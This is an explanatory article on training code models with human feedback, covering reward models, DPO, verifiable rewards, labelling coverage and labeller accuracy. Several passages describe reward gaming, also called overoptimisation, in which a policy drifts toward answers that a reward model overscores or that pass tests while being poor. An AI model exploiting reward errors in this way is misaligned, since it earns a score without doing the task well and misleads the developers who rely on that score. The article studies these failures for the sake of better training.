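# Human feedback for training code models: the cost of labelling, its coverage, and synthetic alternatives

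## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback for code?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A code model, which is a language model that writes and edits programs, first learns to predict text from a very large collection of existing writing and code. The collection contains both good and bad code, so a model trained only to predict it will produce both. RLHF then shifts the model towards the answers people prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says that a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but that its own code should resemble the best code in its training data, even though such code may be rare.

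People supply these judgements one at a time, but programmers can ask a practically unlimited number of questions. So the method relies on a reward model, a separate model that learns from a limited number of human judgements to predict how people would judge answers nobody has looked at.

### One request through the pipeline

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, discusses a user's request for a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file only if it is inside a directory called /safedir. ChatGPT's answer checked whether the absolute path started with the name of the safe directory. This check has two flaws that are easy to miss. It accepts paths in a directory called /safedir_old, which starts with the same characters, and it accepts a symbolic link (an entry that points to a file somewhere else) that sits inside the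 safe directory but leads out of it.

Suppose the policy, which is the model in training, writes two answers to this request. Answer A resolves symbolic links and compares whole directory names, while answer B uses the flawed check. A person reads both and picks A. This choice is a preference label, and the training data records it as a request, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The label does not mean that A works because, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown. Both answers may be wrong, and the model can still learn from the comparison.

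The reward model learns from many thousands of such choices. Developers usually build it from a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, so that it reads a request and one answer and returns a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a labeller would choose A roughly 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1. A score of 2 therefore has no meaning without another score to compare it with, and it doesn't show that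 the code runs.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices probable. For each pair it reduces this loss:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r_preferred − r_rejected)))]

With the scores above and a label for A, the loss is about 0.31. If the labeller had picked B, it would be about 1.31. Labels to which the reward model gave a lower probability also produce larger corrections, because the size of the correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the other outcome (0.27 when the label is A, 0.73 when it is B).

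After that the labellers can go home, at least for a while. The policy writes answers to fresh requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The policy does not chase the score alone, however. Its objective contains a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

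KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one. If β is 0.1 and the policy is 100 times as likely to write answer A as the starting model was, the penalty is 0.1 × log(100), or about 0.46, which reduces a score of 2 to about 1.54.

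Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so a policy whose answers are very different can get high scores for poor work (overoptimisation). Second, the penalty keeps the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model. They start from a mathematical fact about the objective above: the ideal policy gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. One can run this backwards and read an answer's reward off the policy, as β times the logarithm of new probability over old, plus a term that depends only on the request. That last term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry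 formula, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

In this expression, π is the current policy's probability for an answer, π₀ is the starting model's, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger push when the policy currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of A and halving that of B moves the implied preference from 0.50 to only about 0.53. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, but not programming, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) kept a separate reward model and reinforcement learning in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, because an earlier comparison had favoured that route over DPO. DPO saves computation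 and engineering but needs the same preference labels.

### What a label leaves out

The labeller may have chosen answer A because they noticed the symbolic links, or because A was shorter, had clearer comments or had a more familiar layout. The label is the same whatever the reason. The supervision is per-case because the labeller judges one pair without stating a rule that would settle the next, so the reward model has to infer the reason from patterns across the whole dataset. If the safer answers in that dataset also happen to be longer, a preference for length fits the labels about as well as a preference for safety.

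Some projects ask annotators to explain their choices. Wang and colleagues collected more than 40,000 comparisons, 8,857 of them about code, each judged by three to five people. The annotators for code had worked as software engineers. They chose among seven options and wrote a sentence or two of justification. Six options ranged from "slightly better" to "much better" in favour of either answer, and the seventh was for pairs in which neither answer was valid. Written guidelines told the annotators to consider comments and coding style in addition to the standard criteria. However, a conventional reward model trains on the resulting verdict, without the guidelines or the justification as input.

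Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on their general, scientific and code labels and tested it on RM-Bench, a set of paired right and wrong answers. When both answers were concise, it scored the right one higher 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was the wordier of the two, the figure fell to 59.8%. They trained another reward model on the code labels alone. It picked the correct program in 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a benchmark where only correctness counts and random guessing would score 50%. The same base model trained on all of their labels reached 71.4%. They hypothesize that the annotators had rewarded comments and style along with correctness. If so, the labels were right but covered more than the benchmark tests, and a single score cannot separate correctness from the other qualities. *Lecture 8*, from the slides on Lambert's site, describes preferences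 as multidimensional and "squashed into one number".

### Rules, tests and model judges

A preference label is one of four kinds of supervision that matter for code. They differ mainly in how many model outputs one piece of human work can cover.

A written rule covers a class of cases. For the file-opening request, the rule might be to resolve symbolic links before checking that a path lies inside a permitted directory. This applies to any function that handles untrusted paths, in any programming language, and a reader can dispute or amend it. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and a person or a program then has to apply it to score any code.

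One test can check any number of answers to the same request. Here it could place a file in /safedir_old, call the function, and check that the function does not open it. When training uses such a check as the reward, it is called a verifiable reward. Lambert gives the example of a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, with tests for the values at positions 0, 1 and 10. An answer that passes all three gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0, although some developers give partial credit. Lambert's sample answer gets the full reward even though it calls itself twice at nearly every step, which makes it far too slow for large inputs. A human reviewer might well have objected to that.

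A model judge is a language model that receives the request and both answers and chooses between them. It costs less than a developer and can assess any code that fits in its prompt, including code that can't be run because it is incomplete or hard to set up. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, trained judges that also receive an explicit criterion, so a user can ask which version of the file-opening function is more secure and, separately, which is faster. Liu and colleagues also note that a judge's verdicts are only as reliable as its reasoning and carry its biases.

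In practice, developers mix these kinds of feedback. Lambert describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Composer 2.5 model. The model reviewed records of its own training attempts, using a judging prompt that listed common bugs. The list is a set of written rules that a model applies, and Cursor combined the result with other training signals such as code correctness.

### From InstructGPT to automatic checks

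Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to tasks such as summarising text. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), made it a general method for training language models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers for a supervised training set of about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, they ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts.

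Ranking is an economical way to collect labels because each ranking yields many comparisons. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so 33,000 prompts imply between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. That range overstates how much information the dataset contains, since pairs from one ranking repeat much of the same information. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together. To save money, they had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate experiment, reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had not been trained on.

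Code was a "tiny minority" of InstructGPT's training data, and the instructions generally told labellers to skip prompts that they lacked the expertise to judge. InstructGPT nevertheless answered questions about code more reliably than its base model, GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues thought this important because having people supervise every task would be prohibitively expensive. The evidence is thin, because they showed only a few hand-picked prompts and did not measure the effect. By 2024 OpenAI was collecting judgements of code in earnest. McAleese and colleagues drew on the contractors who labelled ChatGPT's training data, who reported a median of five years' Python experience. They used the same sequence of sampling, rating, reward modelling and reinforcement learning to train a model that writes critiques of code.

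The larger change came at the end of that year. Lambert credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, released in September 2024 and January 2025, as the first models to succeed with large-scale training on verifiable rewards, and the rest of the industry soon followed. The training loop is the one described above, except that a check replaces the reward model. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, no person or model judge scores the attempts in the stage for coding agents (models that work through a task by issuing commands on a computer). This stage uses about 4,000 training tasks. Some come from a program that generates terminal exercises together with their tests. Others come from changes that developers had submitted to public GitHub projects, with tests that fail before the correct fix and pass after it. *CodeGrep* (2026), which trains an agent to find relevant code for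 other coding agents, also contrasts its method with traditional RLHF, since its reward comes from the environment and a fixed formula rather than a human preference model.

People are still part of the process. Developers wrote the GitHub changes that *Rufus-Air* trains on, and somebody has to make sure that a test checks for the right thing. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) states that a test-based reward is faithful only when passing means success at the task the user intended. Preference labels can also cover qualities that matter to programmers but that tests don't measure, such as readable code, sensible comments and a clear explanation of a bug. When Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model against the reward model from their general, scientific and code labels, its score on the coding part of WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, rose from 51.7 to 62.0. Long wrong answers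 had misled this same reward model, which suggests that a reward model can be a poor judge of correctness but still a useful guide to other qualities.

Lambert reports that reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards still undergo a large amount of RLHF, and that the leading labs treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The labs don't publish how much of this data they use, so outsiders can't tell what share of a current code model's training relies on human labels.

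## Why can labellers not cover every programming question?

The earlier example was a request for a Python function that opens files only inside /safedir. Another user might want the same check in Bash, inside a web server that already has its own path-handling code, or for an old version of a library. Any of these differences can change which of two answers is better, and they can occur in any combination.

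### How the cases multiply

*Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CodeArena, a benchmark meant to be as varied as the questions programmers ask. It has 397 questions across 40 categories of task and 44 programming languages, including PowerShell and Google Apps Script, while HumanEval, an older and widely used benchmark, covers one language and one kind of task. To build CodeArena, the team sampled 2,000 questions evenly across the categories, four annotators picked 822 as starting points for new questions, and four senior developers voted on which to keep. But 40 categories and 44 languages make 1,760 combinations, and 397 questions can cover at most 23% of them.

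Libraries add far more cases because each has its own API (the functions it offers and the arguments they accept), and APIs change between releases. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) followed three Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy) through 29 versions. Depending on the library, between 33% and 71% of the tracked functions appeared, disappeared or changed their arguments. One test, which asks a model to recall a function's arguments in a particular version, has 55,094 cases, about six times the number of code samples in HelpSteer3-Preference, the Nvidia dataset described earlier. Those cases cover three libraries in one language, and large projects often depend on hundreds of libraries.

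The best answer can also depend on code outside the request. For example, the best way to open a file may depend on a helper function elsewhere in the project, which a labeller can only take into account if they see it. Wang and colleagues limited the context of each HelpSteer3-Preference sample to 2,000 words, which is enough for a conversation and a few functions but not for a whole project.

Finally, one program can be better than another by several criteria. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) distinguishes functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. The faster of two programs may be harder to read, so a label for one criterion may be wrong for another.

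### A grid for one dataset

HelpSteer3-Preference has 8,857 code samples in 14 languages, counting JavaScript, HTML and CSS as one, as Wang and colleagues do. Python accounts for 38.2% of the samples (about 3,380) and Bash for 1.0% (about 89). If each language's samples were divided evenly among CodeArena's 40 categories, and then among three criteria (correctness, efficiency and security), each combination would have about 28 Python samples and, on average, less than one Bash sample.

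| Language | Share | Samples | Per category | Per category and criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 38.2% | 3,383 | 85 | 28 |
| C# | 5.5% | 487 | 12 | 4 |
| Rust | 1.1% | 97 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Bash | 1.0% | 89 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Bash gets about two samples per category, and less than one when the criteria are separate. Languages outside the 14 get none.

This grid is an illustration. Wang and colleagues did not sort their samples this way, real requests are not spread evenly, and some cells, such as user interfaces in Bash, hardly matter because few people need them. A single label can also reflect several criteria. But the grid has no dimension for libraries, versions or surrounding code, and some of the 8,857 samples are ties, which Wang and colleagues left out when they trained their reward models. The language shares follow those in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users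 had with ChatGPT before April 2023. The dataset therefore has few samples in languages those users rarely asked about. This is a sensible use of a labelling budget, but it does not much help someone who maintains deployment scripts.

### How often is the next question new?

An empty cell matters only if somebody asks a question that falls in it. There is a simple way to estimate how often that happens, which Alan Turing devised during his wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953:

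P(next question is of an unseen kind) ≈ N₁ / N

N is the number of questions in the sample, and N₁ is the number of kinds that occur in it exactly once. If we remove one question at random, the chance that the rest of the sample contains no other question of its kind is N₁/N, because N₁ of the N questions are the only examples of their kind. The next question a user sends is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so the chance that its kind is missing from the sample is about N₁/N.

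Suppose a company labels answers to 10,000 questions, sorts the questions into kinds by language, library and task, and finds 1,500 kinds with a single question each. The estimate is 1,500 / 10,000, so about 15% of incoming questions will be of a kind that no labeller has seen. The company then labels another 10,000, and the number of single-question kinds rises to 2,400 because the new batch brings rare kinds of its own. The estimate is now 2,400 / 20,000, or 12%, so doubling the labelling has reduced the estimated unseen share by three percentage points.

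The estimated share of unseen questions depends heavily on what counts as a kind of question. If a kind is just a programming language, nearly every kind occurs many times and the estimate is close to zero. If a kind includes the exact version of every library, almost every question is the only one of its kind and the estimate approaches 100%. The formula also assumes that the next question comes from the same population as the sample. This assumption fails if the question is about a library released after the sampling, or if people have changed what they use code models for. In both cases the true share is likely to be higher than the estimate.

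### Why many cells can stay empty

A reward model can still score answers correctly on a kind of question that nobody labelled. It is built on a language model already trained on code in many languages, so it mainly needs the labels to learn what people prefer. If it learns from Python examples that people prefer code that checks its inputs, it may apply the same preference to Go. If this worked reliably, most kinds of question could go unlabelled.

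The best-known evidence for this is InstructGPT, whose labellers saw very little code. In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, the prompt shows a short function for computing binomial coefficients and asks what its list C is for. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained in a paragraph what the list stores. Ouyang and colleagues note that the explanation isn't quite correct, and that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time. In their view, InstructGPT had generalised the notion of "following instructions". That seems fair, but following instructions is a narrower achievement than generalising good judgement about code.

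Paul and colleagues measured transfer by training versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 50,000 preference pairs each, varying the programming languages in the pairs. They then tested how often each version picked the better of two pieces of code, where guessing would score 50%.

| Languages in the training pairs | Python | JavaScript | Java | Go | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 85.2% | 83.6% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
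| Python only | 86.0% | 83.4% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 69.8% |
| Java only | 81.4% | 82.1% | 87.9% | 75.4% | 79.6% |

The Python-only model did far better than chance in Go, though its preference training included no Go pairs. It did almost as well in JavaScript as the model that had trained on JavaScript. Python and JavaScript both check the types of values while a program runs, and Paul and colleagues found that transfer was better between languages that are alike in this respect. But labels in the target language still helped a great deal. Spreading the same 50,000 pairs over eight languages lowered the score in Python by less than one percentage point and raised it in Go by 15. Paul and colleagues describe the differences across languages as small for all of these models, which is hard to reconcile with the Python-only model's 16-point gap between Python and C++.

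This experiment has two limitations. The eight languages are all common ones on which the underlying model had been trained extensively, so the results may not hold for rarer languages. Also, most of the pairs did not come from labellers. Paul and colleagues took many of them from GitHub, treating the code after a developer's change as better than the code before it, and others from programming contests or from model-written answers with deliberate bugs.

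Transfer between criteria was weaker. A version trained only on correctness pairs scored 90.3% on correctness but 58.8% on speed, while one trained only on speed pairs scored 82.7% on speed. Reward models from other developers also scored lower on speed than on correctness. One 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia scored 88.8% on correctness and 61.3% on speed. Most of these models also did much worse on correctness when the code came from GitHub changes instead of contest problems. Paul and colleagues' models did well on all these tests, but part of their lead may come from the fact that the team collected much of the training data and the benchmark with the same procedure, though from different repositories.

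Other work also finds that the ability to judge correctness transfers best. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), models that score the individual steps of a solution improved code generation about as much when trained on mathematics as when trained on code. Paul and colleagues found that reward models for mathematics did better than average on code, but only at judging whether algorithmic code was correct.

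Transfer can also run from code to other subjects. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model that was trained only on code but beat a general-purpose model, SkyworkRM, at judging code (76.9 against 73.6 on RM-Bench), mathematics (79.9 against 75.0) and chat (83.0 against 80.6). Its advantage on code did not hold on the benchmark that Paul and colleagues built, where the 8-billion-parameter CodeScaler averaged 79.1% and a Skywork model of the same size averaged 80.0%.

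### Libraries that change and tasks that grow

Transfer can give a model a general preference, such as one for code that handles errors, but it can't teach the model facts that were in neither the labels nor its earlier training, such as how a new or changed API works.

Cipollone and colleagues tested how well code models distinguish between versions of a library. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among the strongest models they tested, scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on functions that had stayed the same. Stating the required version in the prompt made no measurable difference. Adding a description of the function, without its name, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. When the models made mistakes, they usually chose a real but wrong function from the same library, and some of their wrong answers would have been correct in another version.

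These models worked without tools, and a coding agent could look up the documentation. Cipollone and colleagues reply that an agent does so only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and that familiar calls often still run in the new version, so nothing alerts it. They did not test reward models, but developers build those from language models like these, so a reward model probably confuses versions in the same way. Its labels can also go out of date. If a library changes what a function does, a label that correctly favoured a call to it in 2023 may favour the wrong answer today.

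More training examples about other functions may not teach a model to use a new one. For *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected functions that were new or had changed since December 2023, and wrote 1,670 tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, could not solve unaided. The model solved 67.2% of the tasks when the prompt included examples of the function's use, and 43.0% when it included only the function's name and arguments. They then trained the model on tasks for 80% of the functions and tested it on the rest. The training helped a good deal when the prompt also contained information about the unfamiliar function, and hardly at all when it didn't. So the model had become better at using documentation but still needed it. The training used worked solutions, not preference labels, but preference labels about other functions have the same limitation because they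 contain no information about the new one.

Long agent tasks are harder to assess because a person judging an agent's work has to follow every step. If the agent takes 50 steps and has two reasonable choices at each, there are about 10¹⁵ possible routes through one task. Public preference data covers much smaller pieces of work. In HelpSteer3-Preference the average answer about code is 2,101 characters long, and Paul and colleagues used only GitHub changes that affected a single file. A reward model's good accuracy on pairs like these is weak evidence that it can rank two long attempts at repairing a large project, where the decisive mistake may be a wrong guess at step 12.

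### When the policy leaves its labels behind

Even if users kept asking the same questions, the labels would become less useful as training led the policy to write answers that it rarely wrote when the labellers were working. Researchers call this distribution shift, and it is one cause of the overoptimisation described earlier.

The file-opening request shows how a small error can grow. Suppose the starting model writes a certain flawed answer once in 10,000 attempts, so rarely that no labeller sees it, and the reward model scores it 3 points too high. Averaged over the starting model's answers, this mistake adds 9 / 10,000, or 0.0009, to the squared error of the scores, too little for anyone to notice. But the policy gets a high reward whenever it writes that answer, so training makes the answer more common. Once the policy writes it half the time, the same mistake adds 4.5, or 5,000 times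 as much.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this idea into a theorem. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between the new policy's probability of writing an answer and the starting model's:

C = max [π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

In the example above, C is at least 5,000. The trained policy falls short of the best possible policy by at most a constant times C × √ε, where ε is the average squared error of the reward on the starting model's answers. If ε is 0.01 and scores range over a few points, this guarantee is useful when C is 5, since C × √ε is 0.5, but meaningless when C is 1,000, since C × √ε is then 100.

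How much coverage a method needs depends on how it trains. Song and colleagues proved that direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs C to be limited for every policy that training could produce, because DPO trains only on the answers in its dataset. Suppose a request has three possible answers and the starting model only ever generates the first two. DPO can fit the preferences between those two almost perfectly and still shift some probability to the third, which nobody has judged. In RLHF with a separate reward model, the policy generates new answers during training and the KL penalty applies to all of them, so C only has to be limited for policies that stay close to the starting model.

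This is an advantage for RLHF, but the guarantee can be very loose. The proof limits the KL divergence to 2R/β, where R is the largest score the reward model can give. With R at 5 and β at 0.1, the limit is 100, and Song and colleagues point out that C can grow exponentially even when the divergence has a limit. They tested their ideas on summarisation and chat, not on code. The theorem also assumes that the requests stay the same, so it covers new answers to old questions but not questions about new libraries or languages.

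*D2PO* (2024) measured the same kind of decline by comparing a fixed reward model's choices with the true reward on pairs of answers from the current policy. The reward model's accuracy generally fell as training went on, and mathematics was one of the tasks where it fell most.

Labelling can continue while the model trains. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) collected comparisons of the current policy's answers throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times at regular intervals. If the labellers fell behind, training paused until they caught up. Collecting labels during training mattered for summarisation but not for simpler style tasks, so the need for fresh labels seems to depend on the task. Ouyang and colleagues describe the same cycle for InstructGPT, though most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

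*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a way to get more out of existing labels by retraining the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to labels on answers that the current policy is likely to write. This improved summarisation and chat without new labels. But the method can only reweight answers that somebody has labelled, so it would not correct the flawed file-opening answer that no labeller saw.

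Labelling work does not end while a product is in use. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat system's model between January 2024 and April 2025. The developers rebuilt part of the training data from recent user conversations at every update. A code assistant's data needs refreshing for the same reason, and also because libraries change.

Labelling also gets harder in later rounds. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes collecting comparisons from the newest policies to get more data on high-scoring answers, where a reward model has to learn subtler distinctions. An early policy often produces one program that works and one that plainly doesn't, but a later policy may produce two that both look right, and the labeller has to find the flaw that separates them.

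## How accurately do people judge code?

Measuring how often labellers are right requires knowing the right answers beforehand. Liu and colleagues, who trained the criterion-based judges described earlier, assembled a benchmark called CodePrefBench from 1,219 pairs of Python programs with known answers. In 660 pairs one program is correct and the other isn't, in 352 one is faster, and in 207 one has a security weakness that the other lacks. Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. Two-thirds of the team had computer science degrees, 95% had programmed for more than two years, and 43% rated their own Python as advanced.

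The developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes each on a pair (6.8 for correctness, about 9 for efficiency or security), so one majority verdict took 23.4 minutes of combined work. None of them reported low confidence in any category.

| Criterion | Chose the better program | Called it a tie | Chose the worse program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
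| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% |

A tie earned half a point, so calling every pair a tie would have scored 50%. The last column gives the published scores. The other columns are derived from those scores and the range of uncertain answers that Liu and colleagues give beside each one.

The security score of 59.7% is close to chance mainly because the developers called almost three-quarters of the pairs equally secure. When they did choose, they were right about 87% of the time, so they rarely picked the vulnerable program. On efficiency they chose more often but were right only 78% of the time. People who build reward models often leave ties out of the training set, so a missed security weakness would usually produce no label, whereas a wrong judgment about speed would add a label favouring the slower program.

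Most projects can't afford three developers per pair, and a single labeller is probably less accurate. If each developer is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right with this probability:

P(majority right) = 3p² − 2p³

If developers made mistakes independently, and leaving ties aside, a majority that is right 84.9% of the time would need individual developers who are right about 76% of the time. In practice, the same details mislead several people, so an individual developer's accuracy is probably somewhat higher.

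The task was also easier than ordinary labelling. One answer in every pair was better, the developers knew which criterion to apply, and Liu and colleagues had removed the comments, which can make faulty code look correct. The developers' notes mention testing programs by hand, so the 84.9% score does not measure reading alone. Most of the tasks were small, self-contained functions, and the study does not show how well the same people would judge a change to a large project.

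### What the answer key can get wrong

Liu and colleagues used three automatic sources, usually called oracles, to determine the correct answers. Each oracle can be wrong, in which case a developer who answered correctly would be marked wrong.

The oracle for correctness was a set of tests. The wrong program in each pair came from a language model and had failed at least one test, and the right one was written by a person. The test suites extend those of two older benchmarks with many added cases to catch subtle bugs. A failed test is fairly direct evidence of a fault, but if the test demands something that the request doesn't state, the "wrong" program may only reflect another reading of the request. The human solution could also contain a bug that no test triggers.

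For efficiency, the oracle counted the instructions that the processor executed on a demanding input. This count is more repeatable than clock time, but it leaves out time spent waiting for memory or a disk, and the winner can depend on the input. In one benchmark pair, the programs search a list for repeated items. One of them wastefully copies the rest of the list at every step but stops as soon as it finds a repeat, so it does well if a repeat comes early and could lose if there is none. A developer who imagined a different input from the one in the benchmark might reasonably have chosen the other program.

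Security had the weakest oracle, a static analyser, which inspects code without running it and flags patterns known to be risky. Liu and colleagues started from 351 Python programs that static analysers had flagged, asked GPT-4o to repair each one, and ran the analysers again to confirm the repair. However, a repair can remove the pattern without removing the weakness, and a flagged pattern can be harmless in context. In one pair, the main difference is that one program uses the hash function SHA-1 and the other uses the stronger SHA-256, which matters a great deal for a digital signature but hardly at all for spotting duplicate files. Some of the "equally secure" verdicts may therefore have been defensible, and the 59.7% is the least certain of the three scores.

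### Agreement is not accuracy

Most preference datasets have no oracle, so their makers report how often labellers agree. Agreement is easier to measure, but labellers can agree and be wrong. For example, one CodePrefBench task requires a function that splits a string at spaces or commas or, if it contains neither, counts the lower-case letters with odd character codes. All three developers overlooked the words "lower-case" and preferred the wrong program.

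The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers each choose answer A half the time, they will agree on half the pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

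For the code in HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.897, which by the usual conventions is very high. They used a weighted version suited to their six-step scale, which runs from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is), with no zero. The weighted version counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two annotators' ratings) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

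Ratings of −3 and 3 differ by 6 and add 36 to the sum of squared differences, while ratings of −1 and 1 differ by 2 and add only 4. Two annotators who disagree about which answer is better therefore barely lower the agreement score if both think the difference is slight. That is reasonable for a scale that measures strength of preference, but a reward model trained only on which answer won would treat −1 and 1 as opposites.

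More importantly, Wang and colleagues calculated the figure after filtering the three to five ratings that each pair received. They dropped a pair if any rater had marked neither answer as valid. Otherwise they kept the three ratings closest together, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2. The final label is the average of the three, rounded to a whole number.

These rules could produce a wrong label for the file-opening request from the first section. Four annotators might prefer the flawed answer because it is shorter, and rate the pair 1, 2, 2 and 2 in its favour. The fifth might notice that this answer accepts paths in /safedir_old, and rate the safer answer much better, at −3. The rules would keep the three ratings of 2, which agree perfectly, and discard the only rating from someone who saw the bug.

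This kind of filtering raises kappa regardless of how the annotators rate. If three annotators each rolled a die to pick one of the six ratings for every pair, the limit on disagreement would remove 72% of the pairs, and weighted kappa on the rest would be about 0.83. Wang and colleagues' annotators were certainly not rating at random, since the best reward model trained on their labels did far better than chance on public benchmarks. But their kappa of 0.897 should be compared with a baseline of about 0.83, and choosing the closest three ratings out of five would probably raise that baseline further. The share of pairs that the filter removed would be more informative than the kappa of the remaining pairs.

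Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement partly to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and the removal of poor annotators. They dropped disputed pairs because they thought the task was probably too subjective or the annotators had missed something important. This is sensible for a training set, but it means the published figure measures agreement on pairs where people found it easy to agree, and is little guide to the hard ones.

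Shared instructions can also produce agreement. Scale AI's annotators, who rated the code, mostly gave firm verdicts of "better", while Translated's annotators, who rated the multilingual answers, mostly gave ratings close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, though easier prompts could also explain the difference.

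The fourth part of CodePrefBench, in which developers were given no criterion and picked the program they would rather use, gives a rough idea of how much disagreement a filter can hide. Liu and colleagues had a model write eight solutions to each of 309 tasks and took the two that differed most. Even so, after three developers had judged each pair, only 145 pairs had verdicts that did not conflict, and more than half the tasks were removed.

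### Why labellers disagree

Sometimes labellers miss faults they are able to recognise, as the developers who overlooked "lower-case" did. In another CodePrefBench task, the wrong program fails only when the input is zero, and the developers couldn't tell the two programs apart because none of them considered that case. OpenAI's contractors also missed bugs in the study of model-written critiques mentioned earlier. Labellers who miss a fault will usually accept the correction once someone points it out.

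Missing domain knowledge is harder to correct, because looking longer doesn't help. In one CodePrefBench pair, both programs look up a running process by its ID number. One calls Python's os.popen, which passes the command through a shell, and the other uses subprocess.run to start the lookup program directly. If an attacker replaces the number with a command that deletes files, the shell will run it, while the second program treats it as meaningless text. All three developers preferred the version with the shell. They could see the relevant line but apparently did not know that it allowed this kind of attack.

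Code for outside services raises the same problem. In *SCCGBench*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked code models to write calls to web services from a description of the user's goal. The requests often looked plausible, but the best model got the service, route and method all right in only 3.76% of cases. Most failures came from a wrong service address. A labeller who didn't know the real address would have to look it up to notice the error. HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators could do this, because their rules allowed web searches but not language models.

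Some disagreements reflect different preferences rather than errors. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected 2,944 pairs of Python solutions that differ in how heavily commented, modular, readable or complex they are. Both solutions in a pair are meant to work. Seventy-three people with software engineering experience rated the pairs on a six-point scale with no neutral option, with three people rating each pair. To qualify, they had to identify the differences between eight sample pairs without a mistake, so they could evidently see how the programs differed, but they still sometimes disagreed about which was better. For two versions of a function that generates Fibonacci numbers, one annotator strongly preferred the version with extensive comments and the other two preferred the sparse one.

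People can reasonably disagree about the comments, because a team that hands code to new staff may want them, while an experienced team may find them a nuisance. Mokhova and colleagues also surveyed 25 software engineers, who confirmed that the importance of all four qualities depends on what the company or project requires.

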